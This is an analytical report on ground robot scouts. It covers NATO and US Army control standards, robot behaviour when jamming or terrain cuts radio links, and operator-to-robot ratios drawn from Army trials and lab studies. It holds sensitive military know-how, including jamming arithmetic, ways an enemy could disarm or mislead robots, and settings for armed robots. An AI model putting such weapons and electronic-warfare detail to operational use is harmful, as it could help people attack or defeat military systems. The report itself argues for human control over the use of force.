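For ground robots, the US Department of Defense developed a separate set of interoperability profiles that specify how to combine existing standards for vehicles, sensors and controllers. NATO adopted these profiles as STANREC 4818, a recommendation rather than a full agreement like STANAG 4586. A NATO presentation, probably from 2024, lists a full agreement, STANAG 4818, as future work, along with a common NATO controller for small ground robots and drones.

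A robot scout may also have to share data with aircraft and boats. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems*, a German research paper, noted that no NATO standard yet covered air, land and sea together. STANAG 4817 is meant to fill that gap. According to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025), it began as a standard for directing uncrewed vessels and later grew to cover the tasks people give individual vehicles and the reports the vehicles send back. In 2025, a NATO task force in the Baltic Sea used it to put the positions and detections of uncrewed vessels into a shared picture.

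This is encouraging because the vessels had to solve some of the same problems with message formats and shared maps. But a trial at sea provides little evidence about radio links that hills and trees interrupt. In October 2025, the standard was still in the final stages of development, and NATO's members had not ratified it.

European companies and universities tested ground robots at the ELROB trial in June 2026. The German armed forces originally set up the event at NATO's suggestion, according to Shephard Media's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* (2026). Diehl Defence's vehicle won the load-carrying contest for the second year running. A contest between individual vehicles doesn't test whether one company's control station can take over another company's robot.

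### The US Army's common controller

The US Army has long wanted a single controller for its robots. During work on Future Combat Systems, Roosevelt reported in Defense Daily that a common controller was in development to replace the separate ones for each system. In 2023, Buzzard was still warning against making soldiers carry "nine different controllers".

Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman told DefenseScoop that soldiers who tried different controller designs preferred a laptop, keyboard and mouse to elegant controls in the style of a Formula One car. He thought the physical design mattered less than having the same software behind every controller, so that a soldier could switch robots without learning a new system. Shared software would also make handover safer, because a new operator under fire wouldn't have to look for an unfamiliar button. The Army hoped to have its first human-machine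 integrated formations, with a common controller, in 2027.

In February 2026, the Army set up an office, Capability Program Executive Mission Autonomy, to make its ground robots, drones and command systems work together. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* reports that different offices had previously bought this equipment and left units to integrate it. Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who presented the office at a trade show in Detroit, wants a single command system for all the robots and drones. He also wants manufacturers to use open interfaces so that other companies' equipment can connect.

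One of the office's teams covers reconnaissance, screening and breaching, and works with the 1st Cavalry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026). That division belongs to III Corps, where the Army plans its autonomous reconnaissance company. When Gibbs spoke, the office was still choosing suppliers for its first three projects.

The Army has made more progress with the network that supports the controllers. On 29 July 2026 it announced that Next Generation Command and Control, which replaces separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data, was ready to expand across the force, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). DVIDS (2026) describes an exercise that May in which the 25th Infantry Division used one data platform to connect sensors, weapons and airspace management from Hawaii, the continental United States and the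 Philippines.

A shared platform should get a robot's report from a control vehicle to the brigade faster, but it won't speed up the link from the robot on the far bank to that vehicle. It will also spread errors, such as a wrong location or a tank reported twice, to more people sooner.

At the Detroit event, someone who had worked on Army robots for years asked Gibbs whether this was "just another reset". Inside Unmanned Systems reports that he answered partly by pointing to private investment in defence and related technology, which reached $49 billion in 2025, twice as much as in 2023. That money should produce better robots, but it won't necessarily make them work together. A more convincing answer would be a test in which one crew hands a moving robot to another, using control stations from different companies, while someone jams one of the links. The testers could count how often the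 robot ends up with two controllers or none, and ask the new operator what the robot has found and which of its requests the last crew refused.

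## What a robot should do when its link is cut

A jammer or a hill can cut a robot scout off from both control vehicles at once. The robot then has only its software and the orders it already carries, so the platoon leader has to choose its lost-link behaviour before it leaves.

### Why ground links fail

Radio signals weaken or vanish when something solid stands between two antennas. On perfectly smooth ground, a robot with an antenna 2 metres high could stay in contact with a 4-metre mast up to about 14 kilometres away, beyond which the curve of the Earth blocks the signal. On real ground, a 10-metre rise can end contact after a few hundred metres. Scouts are especially likely to lose contact, because the ditches and woods that hide them from the enemy also block their signals. According to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov,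 an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers communication the hardest problem with ground robots. Terrain, buildings and tree lines interfere with their signals much more than with those of aerial drones.

A robot can also lose its link by travelling out of range. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres.

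A jammer drowns out the crew's commands with a stronger signal on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a control vehicle and an enemy jammer are 6 kilometres apart and transmit with equal power, a robot halfway between them receives both signals equally strongly. When the robot is 1 kilometre from the jammer and 5 kilometres from the vehicle, the jamming is 25 times as strong as the crew's signal. Scouts therefore tend to lose contact when they get close enough to observe the enemy.

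The link may also fail in only one direction, leaving the crew able to see the robot make a mistake but unable to stop it. In this example, the jamming at the control vehicle is about 30 per cent weaker than the robot's signal, so the crew might still receive pictures from a robot that can no longer receive orders.

Armies also jam themselves by accident. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, by retired US Marine Jorge Rivero, lists both Russian jamming and interference from friendly equipment as reasons Ukrainian operators struggle to keep reliable links.

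Sometimes a crew stays silent on purpose, because transmitting constantly makes it easier to find. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that by August 2025 Russian forces were using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian drone pilots, command posts and jammers. But a robot's software cannot distinguish deliberate silence from jamming unless its orders include a timetable, such as "expect no messages until 3.40 a.m."

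A company can also cut the link. SpaceX blocked Russian users of its Starlink satellite network in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

### How often robots lose contact

Nobody has published a reliable rate for how often ground robots lose contact. Bidochko reports that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20 August 2026, but not how many of the robots lost contact. That figure would be hard to collect, because a robot also goes silent when a drone destroys it. A robot may also stop in the open when its link fails and get hit an hour later, so its loss could be attributed to either the failed link or the strike.

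The available evidence is mostly testimony. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports in *Robots in arms* that Russian robots regularly lost their signal in low ground after the Starlink cut-off. Some operators had to stay close to their robots, which defeats much of the purpose of using them. Rivero, who worked in bomb disposal in Afghanistan in 2013, recalls that his team's missions failed most often because the robot lost line of sight around buildings and ditches. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand. Rivero's robot was an older model and faced a different enemy, but newer radios still have trouble with buildings and ditches.

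A link is more likely to fail during a long mission than a short one. In March 2026, a Ukrainian robot took more than 12 hours to fetch a casualty near Pokrovsk, about 12 kilometres away. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the casualty survived. If a link failed at random once every six hours on average, the chance of completing a mission without a break would be about 85 per cent for a one-hour mission but only about 14 per cent for a 12-hour one. Commanders should therefore expect a scout that has to watch a riverbank all night to lose contact at some point.

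### Relays, cables and onboard navigation

A relay can pass a signal around or over an obstacle. On smooth ground, a drone hovering at 100 metres could reach the robot's antenna from about 47 kilometres away, and it also has a line of sight over most hills. The Insider reports that Russian units send small drones to escort their robots and try to build networks of repeaters. But a drone has to land when its battery runs down, and one that hovers over the far bank may give away the robot's general location.

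Satellite links avoid the problem of hills blocking the signal, but they can still be jammed. Russia's Volna Kupol Garant system points antennas at a passing Starlink satellite and transmits interference so that the satellite cannot receive signals from terminals below. Beskrestnov said Ukraine first recorded such jamming in 2023 but saw no repeated large-scale use until 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications*). Ukrainian drone pilots told Reuters that Russia had installed the jammers near towns and military facilities (South China Morning Post, *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine’s drones*, 2026). They were talking about aerial drones, but Bidochko notes that the jamming affects any ground robot using the same connection.

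Each system costs about $1.5 million and covers about 20 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 2.5 kilometres, according to The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026). Thomas Withington, of the British think tank RUSI, considers this a poor return and says "You just fly around the jammer." A ground robot may not be able to go around if the only ford is inside the circle. Transmitting also reveals the jammer's position, and Ukraine has destroyed several. Accounts differ on how easily the system can escape an attack. The Insider describes it as not mobile, while Beskrestnov says it sits on trailers and can work in mobile or stationary form.

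A control signal sent over optical fibre cannot be jammed, because it travels through a cable that unrolls behind the robot. But the cable limits the robot's range, and a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can sever it, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out. At the river, the brigade's own vehicles could cut it when they drive through the ford. Fibre is better suited to a robot that goes to one place and stays there than to one that has to search a whole bank.

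Ukrainian crews switch between radio, Starlink, fibre and airborne relays as conditions change. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute, whose priorities Bidochko summarises, wants robots to switch channels automatically. This would help when one channel fails, but a robot in a deep ditch under heavy jamming may have no working channel.

Onboard navigation lets a robot keep moving without a link. An enemy who jams radio will often jam GPS too, so the robot has to estimate its position from its wheels and cameras. If the estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, the robot will be 30 metres off after 3 kilometres, enough to miss a cleared lane through a minefield. Landmarks or radio beacons can correct the drift. Ryan reports that Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps used ground beacons to keep its drones flying through heavy GPS jamming during Operation Vivaldi.

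DARPA's RACER vehicles can drive cross-country without GPS, but most robots at the front are much less capable. According to Bidochko, most so-called autonomous systems follow preset paths or avoid simple obstacles. Adding computing power to the robot makes it more expensive, and computing elsewhere requires the link that has failed. Even a robot with excellent navigation still has to get its reports to the people who need them.

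### What a robot can do on its own

The software needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. If it waits only 10 seconds, the robot may abandon its task whenever it passes behind a barn. If it waits 10 minutes, a robot moving at 15 kilometres per hour can drive another 2.5 kilometres without anyone able to correct it. A sensible compromise is for the robot to slow down and seek cover after a few seconds, and change its plan only after several minutes.

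The simplest lost-link behaviour is to stop. Friendly troops then know roughly where the robot is, and it can't drive into anything new. Beskrestnov says Ukrainian robots that lose their link either stop or go out of control, and stopping is the better outcome. But a robot that stops on an open road is an easy target, and one that stops behind a hill that blocks its signal won't regain the link while it stays there.

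Returning protects the robot and any pictures it has stored. Going back a short distance is often enough to restore contact, because the last place where the robot had it may be just 50 metres back. A full return, though, leaves the far bank unwatched and may lead the enemy to the control vehicles. Friendly soldiers might also fire on a vehicle approaching from the enemy's side. If the enemy learns that the robots go home when they lose contact, it can clear the whole bank of scouts by jamming their links.

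A robot that hides and keeps watching when its link is cut preserves surprise and keeps a camera on the enemy. The Ukrainian scout robot Plyushch can wait in ambush for four days, according to The Insider. The main drawback is that nobody receives the robot's information in time. Near Kostiantynivka, a robot scout detected a Russian column advancing in fog and sent the column's coordinates to drone pilots, who hit it. Without a link, the robot would have recorded the attack, but the pilots would have learned about it too late.

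A robot that continues along its planned route may drive out of the jammed area and regain contact without anyone's help. At 15 kilometres per hour, it would need about 20 minutes to cross the full width of a 20-square-kilometre jammed area. Continuing also saves time, but the plan may be out of date. If the crew has just learned that friendly engineers are laying mines across the route, they can't tell the robot to turn around.

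The most ambitious choice is to continue the whole mission. The robot then picks new routes, decides what to examine and brings its findings back, much as the evacuation robot took a detour when its message failed. This best serves a commander who urgently needs an answer, but it makes mistakes more likely because each new decision builds on earlier ones that nobody has checked.

Any robot that stays out may be captured with its data. At the river, its memory could contain the search boundary, its radio keys and pictures of the ford, which together would reveal where the brigade plans to cross. Encrypting the data and loading only what the robot needs reduce this risk. It needs the 4 a.m. deadline for its report, but not the 5 a.m. start time of the crossing. The platoon leader could also have it erase its memory, but erasure shouldn't begin just because the link fails. Otherwise the enemy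 could use a jammer to erase the pictures the robot went to collect, along with the orders and past refusals that a second crew would need. Erasing the data when someone opens the casing is safer, although a damaged sensor might miss the intrusion.

### Choosing settings for the river

The platoon leader can combine these behaviours and set them separately for each decision. Here a weak link carries short texts and an occasional small picture, but no video:

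| Decision | Good link | Weak link | No link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to drive | Robot chooses a route inside the boundary and asks before adding more than 15 minutes' delay | Same, but the crew cannot teleoperate | Robot tries the last place with contact if it can get there under cover, then goes to a hiding place on its map; it may exceed the delay limit but not the boundary |
| Where to look | Robot follows the planned sectors, and the crew can redirect it | Crew redirects it by text | Robot chooses sectors itself and keeps watching |
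| What an object is | Crew checks the image | Crew checks a small picture, or the label stays "possible" | Label stays "possible", and the robot stores the images |
| What to report | Texts, and images on request | Texts first, then the most urgent picture | Robot stores everything and tries a short text at set times |
| Whether to break cover or launch a drone | Robot asks | Robot asks by text and stays hidden if nobody answers | No |
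| Whether to call for fire | Soldier decides | Soldier decides, after another source confirms the target | Robot cannot request fire; a soldier may still do so from other evidence |
| Whether to shoot | Soldier aims and fires | Gun locked | Gun locked |

As the link gets worse, the robot gains authority to move and look, but never to shoot. The gun becomes harder to use because a soldier can't aim it without video. The robot may exceed its delay limit only because the platoon leader wrote that exception beforehand.

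Suppose robot 2 is hidden in its ditch, with only a weak link to the second control vehicle, when jamming starts at 3.30 a.m. The last place with contact is across an open field, so the robot stays where it is. It keeps its camera on the tree line and tries to send a short text at 3.45 and again at 3.55. If neither text arrives, the platoon leader's map should show the tree line as "possible armoured vehicle, last report 3.30". The map must not show the area as clear just because no new warning has come in.

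Whether the other robots are still in contact can help explain the silence. If all four lose contact at the same time, the likely cause is jamming or a fault at the control vehicle. If only robot 2 goes silent, it may have moved behind something or been destroyed, and another robot could go and look.

The lock on the gun also has to work when messages arrive late. Suppose a soldier approves a shot at 5.20 a.m., but the link fails and the approval reaches the robot at 5.24. By then, a friendly vehicle may have taken the target's place. Each approval should therefore expire after a few seconds. The gun should also stay locked unless the robot keeps receiving permission, because a jammer can block a "stop" command.

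### Whether unreliable links make delegation unavoidable

Supporters of greater autonomy see these failures as a reason to delegate. CSIS calls the "tether" to an operator the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems and warns that most are useless without it. Hepworth and colleagues argue for command by intent partly because links are vulnerable. They cite work by Baltzer and others suggesting that meaningful human control may not be possible where a person can't stay in continuous contact.

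A commander has to decide in advance what the robot will do when its link is cut, since even stopping is a behaviour that someone must choose. That doesn't settle how much the robot should do. Ukraine has carried out its many thousands of missions mainly by remote control, and has accepted heavy losses to do so. The head of the robot maker Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. An army with cheap robots can therefore delegate little to them and buy replacements. This works better for supply runs than for scouting, because a replacement robot can bring more water but may arrive too late to search the far bank.

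The argument for letting a robot move and observe on its own when its link is cut is fairly strong. Its sensors provide much of the information it needs to avoid a tree or follow a vehicle with its camera, and a poor choice usually loses time or one machine. The crew may still have important information that the robot lacks, such as where friendly engineers are working. Choosing boundaries and hiding places beforehand reduces that danger.

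The argument for giving a robot more autonomy when its link is cut is much weaker for the use of force. A lost link stops a soldier from approving a shot, and it also stops news that the enemy is surrendering, that a friendly patrol has changed its route or that a vehicle in the trees belongs to a farmer. The robot would get more authority to kill just when it had less of the information needed to do so safely. The enemy could also choose when this happened by jamming the link, and send out decoys to draw the robot's fire.

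### An armed robot that jamming can disarm

The best argument against requiring a robot to hold fire when cut off is that the enemy could easily disarm it by jamming its link. They could then drive past the robot and perhaps capture its gun. This would be a serious problem for a robot guarding a road by itself. According to The Insider, one Ukrainian machine-gun robot controlled a village crossroads for six weeks while Russian troops regularly tried to attack through it. If jamming had stopped the robot from firing during an attack, the road might have been open to them.

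Fibre suits a guard like that because the guard moves very little. Soldiers or artillery can cover the same road, so the defence doesn't depend on one radio link. An army can also attack the jammer. Samuel Bendett, of the US research organisation CNA, told The Insider that the Russian satellite jammer becomes a "powerful beacon" when it transmits. But finding and hitting the jammer could take longer than an enemy vehicle needs to pass the crossroads.

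Commanders who still want the robot to fire when cut off could give it permission in advance, within set limits. Jamming makes a limit on area less dependable, because a robot that has lost GPS may misjudge where the permitted area ends. An enemy who transmits false GPS signals could also shift the robot's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

The robots at the river need such permission much less. The platoon leader would keep their guns locked before 5 a.m. even with a perfect link. Once the crossing starts, the brigade can put crewed vehicles on the near bank to cover the road to the ford. Jamming may still keep the robots' warnings from reaching the brigade, but the vehicle crews can fire without waiting for a signal from the far bank.

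## How many robots one crew can supervise

When the radio links do work, the robots at the river send requests, warnings and pictures to their crews. An operator with one robot can study every picture, but an operator with eight has to ignore some of them or let the robots wait. The number of robots per operator therefore limits which decisions a commander can realistically keep for people.

### The standard estimate

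Engineers usually start with a formula that Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, set out for robots that all work alike. It needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended, on average, before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long an operator then needs to get it working well again. While one robot works unattended, the operator can help others, so:

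robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that is working unattended in the meantime.

Suppose each robot at the river can search for 90 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. The operator can help three other robots in those 90 seconds, so one operator could manage 90/30 + 1 = 4 robots.

When the robots come under fire, each can be left alone for only 30 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, because the operator has to find it cover and look for the shooter. The formula gives 30/60 + 1 = 1.5, which in practice means one robot per operator, since two robots would need 120 seconds of attention in every 90-second cycle. A platoon that had needed only one operator for four robots would now need at least three, or four if each robot had its own operator.

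The answer also depends on how well the robots must perform. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher standard means a shorter neglect time. A robot that only has to stay out of ditches might manage ten minutes alone, but if it also has to notice hidden vehicles, someone may need to look through its camera every minute. A figure measured for driving is therefore a poor guide to how many robots a crew can supervise while scouting.

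One operator can supervise a mixed team if each robot can wait while the operator helps all the others. Suppose three robots are hidden and can each wait ten minutes, while a fourth is crossing broken ground and can wait only 60 seconds. If the three hidden robots each need 30 seconds of help at the same moment, the operator will be busy for 90 seconds and the fourth may get stuck. The obvious remedy is to help the moving robot first.

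Operators differ too. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to. An army that measures neglect and interaction times with the manufacturer's engineers may therefore overestimate how many robots its own soldiers can supervise.

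### Why four robots would be too many

Four is an upper limit, reachable only if the operator never rests and switches instantly from one robot to the next. Operators need time to work out what the next robot has been doing. If that takes 10 seconds, each robot needs 40 seconds of the operator's time, and the limit falls to three.

The formula also assumes that the robots need help one after another. If all four need it at once, the last one waits 90 seconds. Some bunching happens even when the robots have nothing to do with each other. The figures below come from a simple queueing model, in which the times vary randomly around the same averages of 90 and 30 seconds and switching takes no time:

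| Robots | Share of the time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | None |
| 2 | 47% | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 65% | 18 seconds |
| 4 | 79% | 31 seconds |

With four robots, the operator is idle for a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs help still waits about half a minute. The operator's idle time therefore doesn't show that there is room for another robot.

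Combat makes the bunching much worse, because one event can affect every robot. Shelling sends them all looking for cover, and a column of vehicles on the road sets off four reports of the same thing. Crandall and colleagues restrict their formula to independent robots, where no robot's performance depends on another's and none can do another's job, so it doesn't cover robots that scout one riverbank together.

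The same problem comes up outside the army. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person supervising ten robot arms as they learn tasks such as handling a test tube would be busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The estimate is based on how often a single arm needed help. The paper warns that these averages don't show the most alerts that could arrive at once or the longest an arm might have to wait. It suggests pausing only the arm that needs help while the others carry on.

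A scout can pause too, if it is under cover. If the robots at the river move from one covered position to the next and ask for help before they leave cover, a 90-second wait will delay them but probably won't lead to the loss of a robot. Two operators could also share all four robots. In the same model, the average wait falls from 8 seconds when each operator has two robots to about 3 seconds when either can help any robot. But both operators then have to keep track of four robots, so switching takes longer, and each change of operator involves a small handover.

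### What the US Army's trials found

The US Army tested crew sizes with real vehicles in its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, which it gave up in 2025. The first trial with soldiers took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that soldiers in two control vehicles built on the Bradley fighting vehicle ran four surrogate robots converted from M113 armoured personnel carriers.

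Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that two control vehicles, with two robots each, carried twelve soldiers in total. Four soldiers crewed the vehicles, and the other eight worked as operators and gunners for the robots.

Each of the four robot crews faced seven gunnery engagements, and together they reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28. Most of the failures came from the least experienced crew, which took too long to find targets and then to fire at them. Even after substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand that the vehicles could have done. One possible reason is that the robots had to drive slowly in autonomous mode for safety. Automation that soldiers don't use saves no work, so an estimate based on what the software can do may overstate how many robots one crew can supervise.

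The trial also found problems that would add to the work of supervision. Software that helped the gunner recognise targets worked while the robot was stationary, but the programme's leaders still had to get it working on the move. The Army was much happier with a map that showed soldiers where the robots were. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, reports the Army found that two people could drive, shoot and communicate in the crewed vehicles, but would need technology to reduce the mental burden on long operations.

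The second trial, at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2022, was three times as large. A cavalry squadron used six control vehicles and twelve robots in four platoons, and carried out reconnaissance and security tasks against soldiers from another regiment. Each control vehicle still had two robots. Aliotta quotes a network specialist who heard soldiers discussing how one robot might let them take fewer people on a mission, but this was a hope about future crews, and the article includes no measurements of workload.

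In 2024 the ratio got worse. After testing at Fort Irwin, California, that year, Army leaders expected to need one control vehicle with five soldiers for every two robots. One soldier would drive the control vehicle, and two pairs would each operate a robot remotely. In late July, the same squadron that had worked at Fort Hood tried to run four surrogate robots from two control vehicles on reconnaissance and security missions. The platoon couldn't do it effectively, and the Army added a third control vehicle.

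Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* gives two different ratios for this trial. Its subheading gives three control vehicles for every two robots, but its text gives three for four robots. The text is almost certainly right, because it describes how the unit had four robots and two planned control vehicles, then needed a third. The Army did not confirm how many soldiers each vehicle carried, but if it was five, the platoon went from ten soldiers to fifteen, or almost four for each robot.

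| Trial | Control vehicles | Ground robots | Robots per control vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fort Hood, 2022 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| July 2024, as planned | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| July 2024, after the change | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

The 2024 trial is good evidence that a ratio from one exercise may fail in the next. The squadron had run robots before, so the result is hard to blame on inexperience. But the trial doesn't show that robots need more people as they improve, because soldiers mostly teleoperated the robots, and it is unclear from the published account which task overwhelmed the two crews. They may have had too much to do, or they may have needed a third vehicle in a different place to keep radio contact.

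Driving software has improved a lot since then. At Fort Knox in October 2026, four vehicles drove and searched for targets by themselves, though people still supervised them. Okdiario reports that operators watched the vehicles' movements and communications from a room. This is much easier than working in the back of an armoured vehicle bouncing across a field, so a crew that can manage four robots from a room may be too small in battle.

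### The September 2026 simulation

An Army Research Laboratory study of 30 September 2026 is more encouraging. According to Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation that consisted of:

- one crewed control vehicle
- two robotic combat vehicles
- an aircraft from Future Vertical Lift, the Army's programme for new helicopters and similar aircraft
- a shared supply of "launched effects", which are small drones that a larger vehicle or aircraft sends out

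People controlled the enemy, and conditions were contested, so the soldiers could not just learn a fixed script. They adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate. Their subjective workload, meaning how hard they felt they were working, stayed stable as the missions became more complex. The researchers took this as a sign that soldiers could use such a formation without an unsustainable mental burden.

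This result is useful because adding aircraft and drones to a ground crew's job could easily have overloaded the crew. Workload may have stayed stable because the automation did the extra work, or because the soldiers got better with practice, especially if the harder missions came later in the two weeks. The soldiers may also have skipped some of the work, for instance by looking at fewer pictures. Only a measure of performance, such as how many enemy vehicles they missed, would rule this out, and Military Times reports no such figures.

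Soldiers' ratings can also differ from their performance. When soldiers at an Army laboratory in New Jersey tried eight controllers for teleoperated ground vehicles in simulation, some preferred one controller but performed better with another, according to EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*. Similarly, a soldier could feel comfortable supervising four robots while missing half of what they find.

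The study provides even less evidence about how many robots one person can supervise. Its crew of thirteen soldiers for two ground robots, an aircraft and some drones was generous by the standards of the earlier trials. The soldiers also weren't tired from a night in a real vehicle, and no robot got stuck in real mud. The result supports the claim that a well-staffed team can combine air and ground robots. To test whether a brigade could use fewer soldiers this way, researchers would need to repeat the missions with ten people, then seven, and see when performance dropped.

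### Software that shares the work

If contact with the enemy can cut the number of robots one operator can supervise from four to one, an army could assign enough operators to handle contact, but some would be idle the rest of the time. The alternative is adaptive automation, in which software takes over more tasks when the operator is overloaded and gives them back when the workload falls. It can switch on after a particular event, such as incoming fire, or when the operator's performance or heart rate changes.

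Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009). The study is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is unusually clear. Participants in a simulated reconnaissance mission identified targets in pictures from a drone, planned routes for a ground robot, answered radio messages and watched for changes on a map. They worked in three conditions: with no help, with software that recognised the drone's targets for them throughout, and with the same software switched on only when they started missing changes on the map.

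With either kind of help, participants noticed more changes, understood the situation better and reported less workload. Help that switched on when needed reduced workload and improved noticing of changes more than help that was always on, which is slightly surprising because it gave participants less help overall.

This design would be a problem at the river because the software took over target recognition, and an operator is most likely to be overloaded just after the enemy appears. The platoon would then rely most on the software's labels when a wrong label could do the most harm. The platoon leader could instead let the software take over steering and camera movements when the operator is overloaded, and leave every unchecked label as "possible". The display would also have to show clearly which tasks the software was doing, or a robot might end up with neither the operator nor the software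 handling it.

Another approach is to put a software assistant between the operator and the robots. The Army Research Laboratory's best-known example was RoboLeader, which collected information from the individual robots, worked out new routes when something blocked the old ones, and presented those routes to the operator. The operator could then deal mostly with RoboLeader and spend more time looking for targets.

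In *RoboLeader* (2010), Chen, Barnes and Qu had people search for targets with teams of four or eight simulated ground robots, with and without the RoboLeader assistant. The assistant cut mission time by about 13 per cent, but it did not significantly increase the number of targets people found. People found fewer targets with eight robots than with four, and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The assistant made route planning less work, but a person still had to watch the video, and eight robots produced twice as much of it as four.

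Chen and Barnes then examined what happened when the assistant made mistakes, in *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012). They set its reliability at 60 or 90 per cent, and made it prone either to false alarms or to missing problems. The type of mistake affected how well people did at tasks that required scanning the display, including finding targets. This makes sense, because each type uses up attention the assistant was supposed to save, but in a different way. A false alarm sends the operator to check something that isn't there, while an assistant that misses problems forces the operator to keep checking everything.

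The machines in these experiments are out of date. In August 2026, the same laboratory demonstrated software that lets soldiers direct teams of air and ground robots in ordinary language, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. The laboratory intends this to reduce workload, and it probably will when a soldier wants to send four robots to four places, but it won't necessarily help the soldier look through the pictures they send back.

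Recent studies of supervision mostly fit the older pattern. In *HORUS*, Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025) gave 20 people two real wheeled robots each and asked them to find five markers in a corridor and its side rooms. Half the participants drove the robots by teleoperation. The other half could also choose destinations on a small map in a headset and let the robots drive there on their own.

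| | Teleoperation only | Setting goals on a map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to finish | 11 min 17 s | 8 min 42 s |
| Overall workload (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.43 |
| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Training time | About 7 min | About 18 min |

People who could set goals finished 23 per cent sooner, largely because they sent the two robots to different areas. Those who teleoperated tended to use one robot at a time and leave the other idle. But overall workload was practically the same in both groups. People who no longer had to steer used the time to plan for two robots. With only ten people in each group, the difference in mental demand may be due to chance, but the lower frustration was statistically significant.

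One operator can supervise many more robots by commanding them in groups. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from DARPA's OFFSET programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, although their measured workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold. A person with 100 robots can only direct groups and deal with a few exceptions. If each robot sent one picture every ten minutes, the person would have 6 seconds to look at each picture and no time for anything else.

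Laboratories that train robots have found another way to raise the ratio of robots to people. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots by dividing the work. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches for trouble and resets them, while a teleoperator takes control of whichever robot needs it. This gives each person less to switch between. A platoon could divide the work the same way, but nobody could walk over to a robot on the far bank to see what was wrong, and the platoon's robots, unlike those in the laboratory, would be searching for someone who is hiding from them.

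### Drivers saved and checkers needed

Self-driving robots would clearly require fewer drivers. At Fort Carson, eight soldiers operated four robots. If the robots drove themselves and rarely got stuck, one soldier could probably supervise all four routes, at least until the robots came under fire.

Automating the driving saves less work than it seems to, because a driver who watches the robot's video is also a lookout. Stevenson measured the two workloads separately in an experiment where drivers and lookouts worked in teams with different kinds of assistance. Automation significantly reduced the driver's workload but didn't change the lookout's, which was higher overall. If scouting is mainly a lookout's job, automating the driving reduces only the easier part of the work.

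Checking reports can take up much of the time saved. Suppose each of the four robots at the river flags one possible vehicle every five minutes, and each review takes 68 seconds, the average for operators with no driving to do in the Australian search-and-rescue experiment. The reviews would take 272 of every 300 seconds, or about 91 per cent of one soldier's time. At 10 seconds each, they would take about 13 per cent.

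One person who spends 10 seconds on each picture could in theory check the reports of 30 robots, but someone who spends 68 seconds could check only four. A large number of robots per operator may therefore mean either that the software is excellent or that the operator barely looks at the pictures. A commander who hears that one soldier can supervise 30 robots should ask how long the soldier spends on each picture and how many planted mistakes the soldier catches at that speed.

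Better recognition software would help in the same way as better driving software. If it flagged half as many objects without missing more real vehicles, the careful soldier's load would fall from 91 to 45 per cent. But engineers can also cut alerts by making the software less sensitive, which would reduce the measured workload too but leave more tanks undetected.

Adding drones also brings more work. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 students and researchers to watch for hazards around a simulated self-driving vehicle, which was sometimes a ground vehicle and sometimes a drone. Participants were less aware of the situation around the drone and found monitoring it harder, partly because hazards could approach it from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 positions on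 one level for the ground vehicle. A robot scout that launches a drone therefore gives its operator a second vehicle to watch, and probably a harder one.

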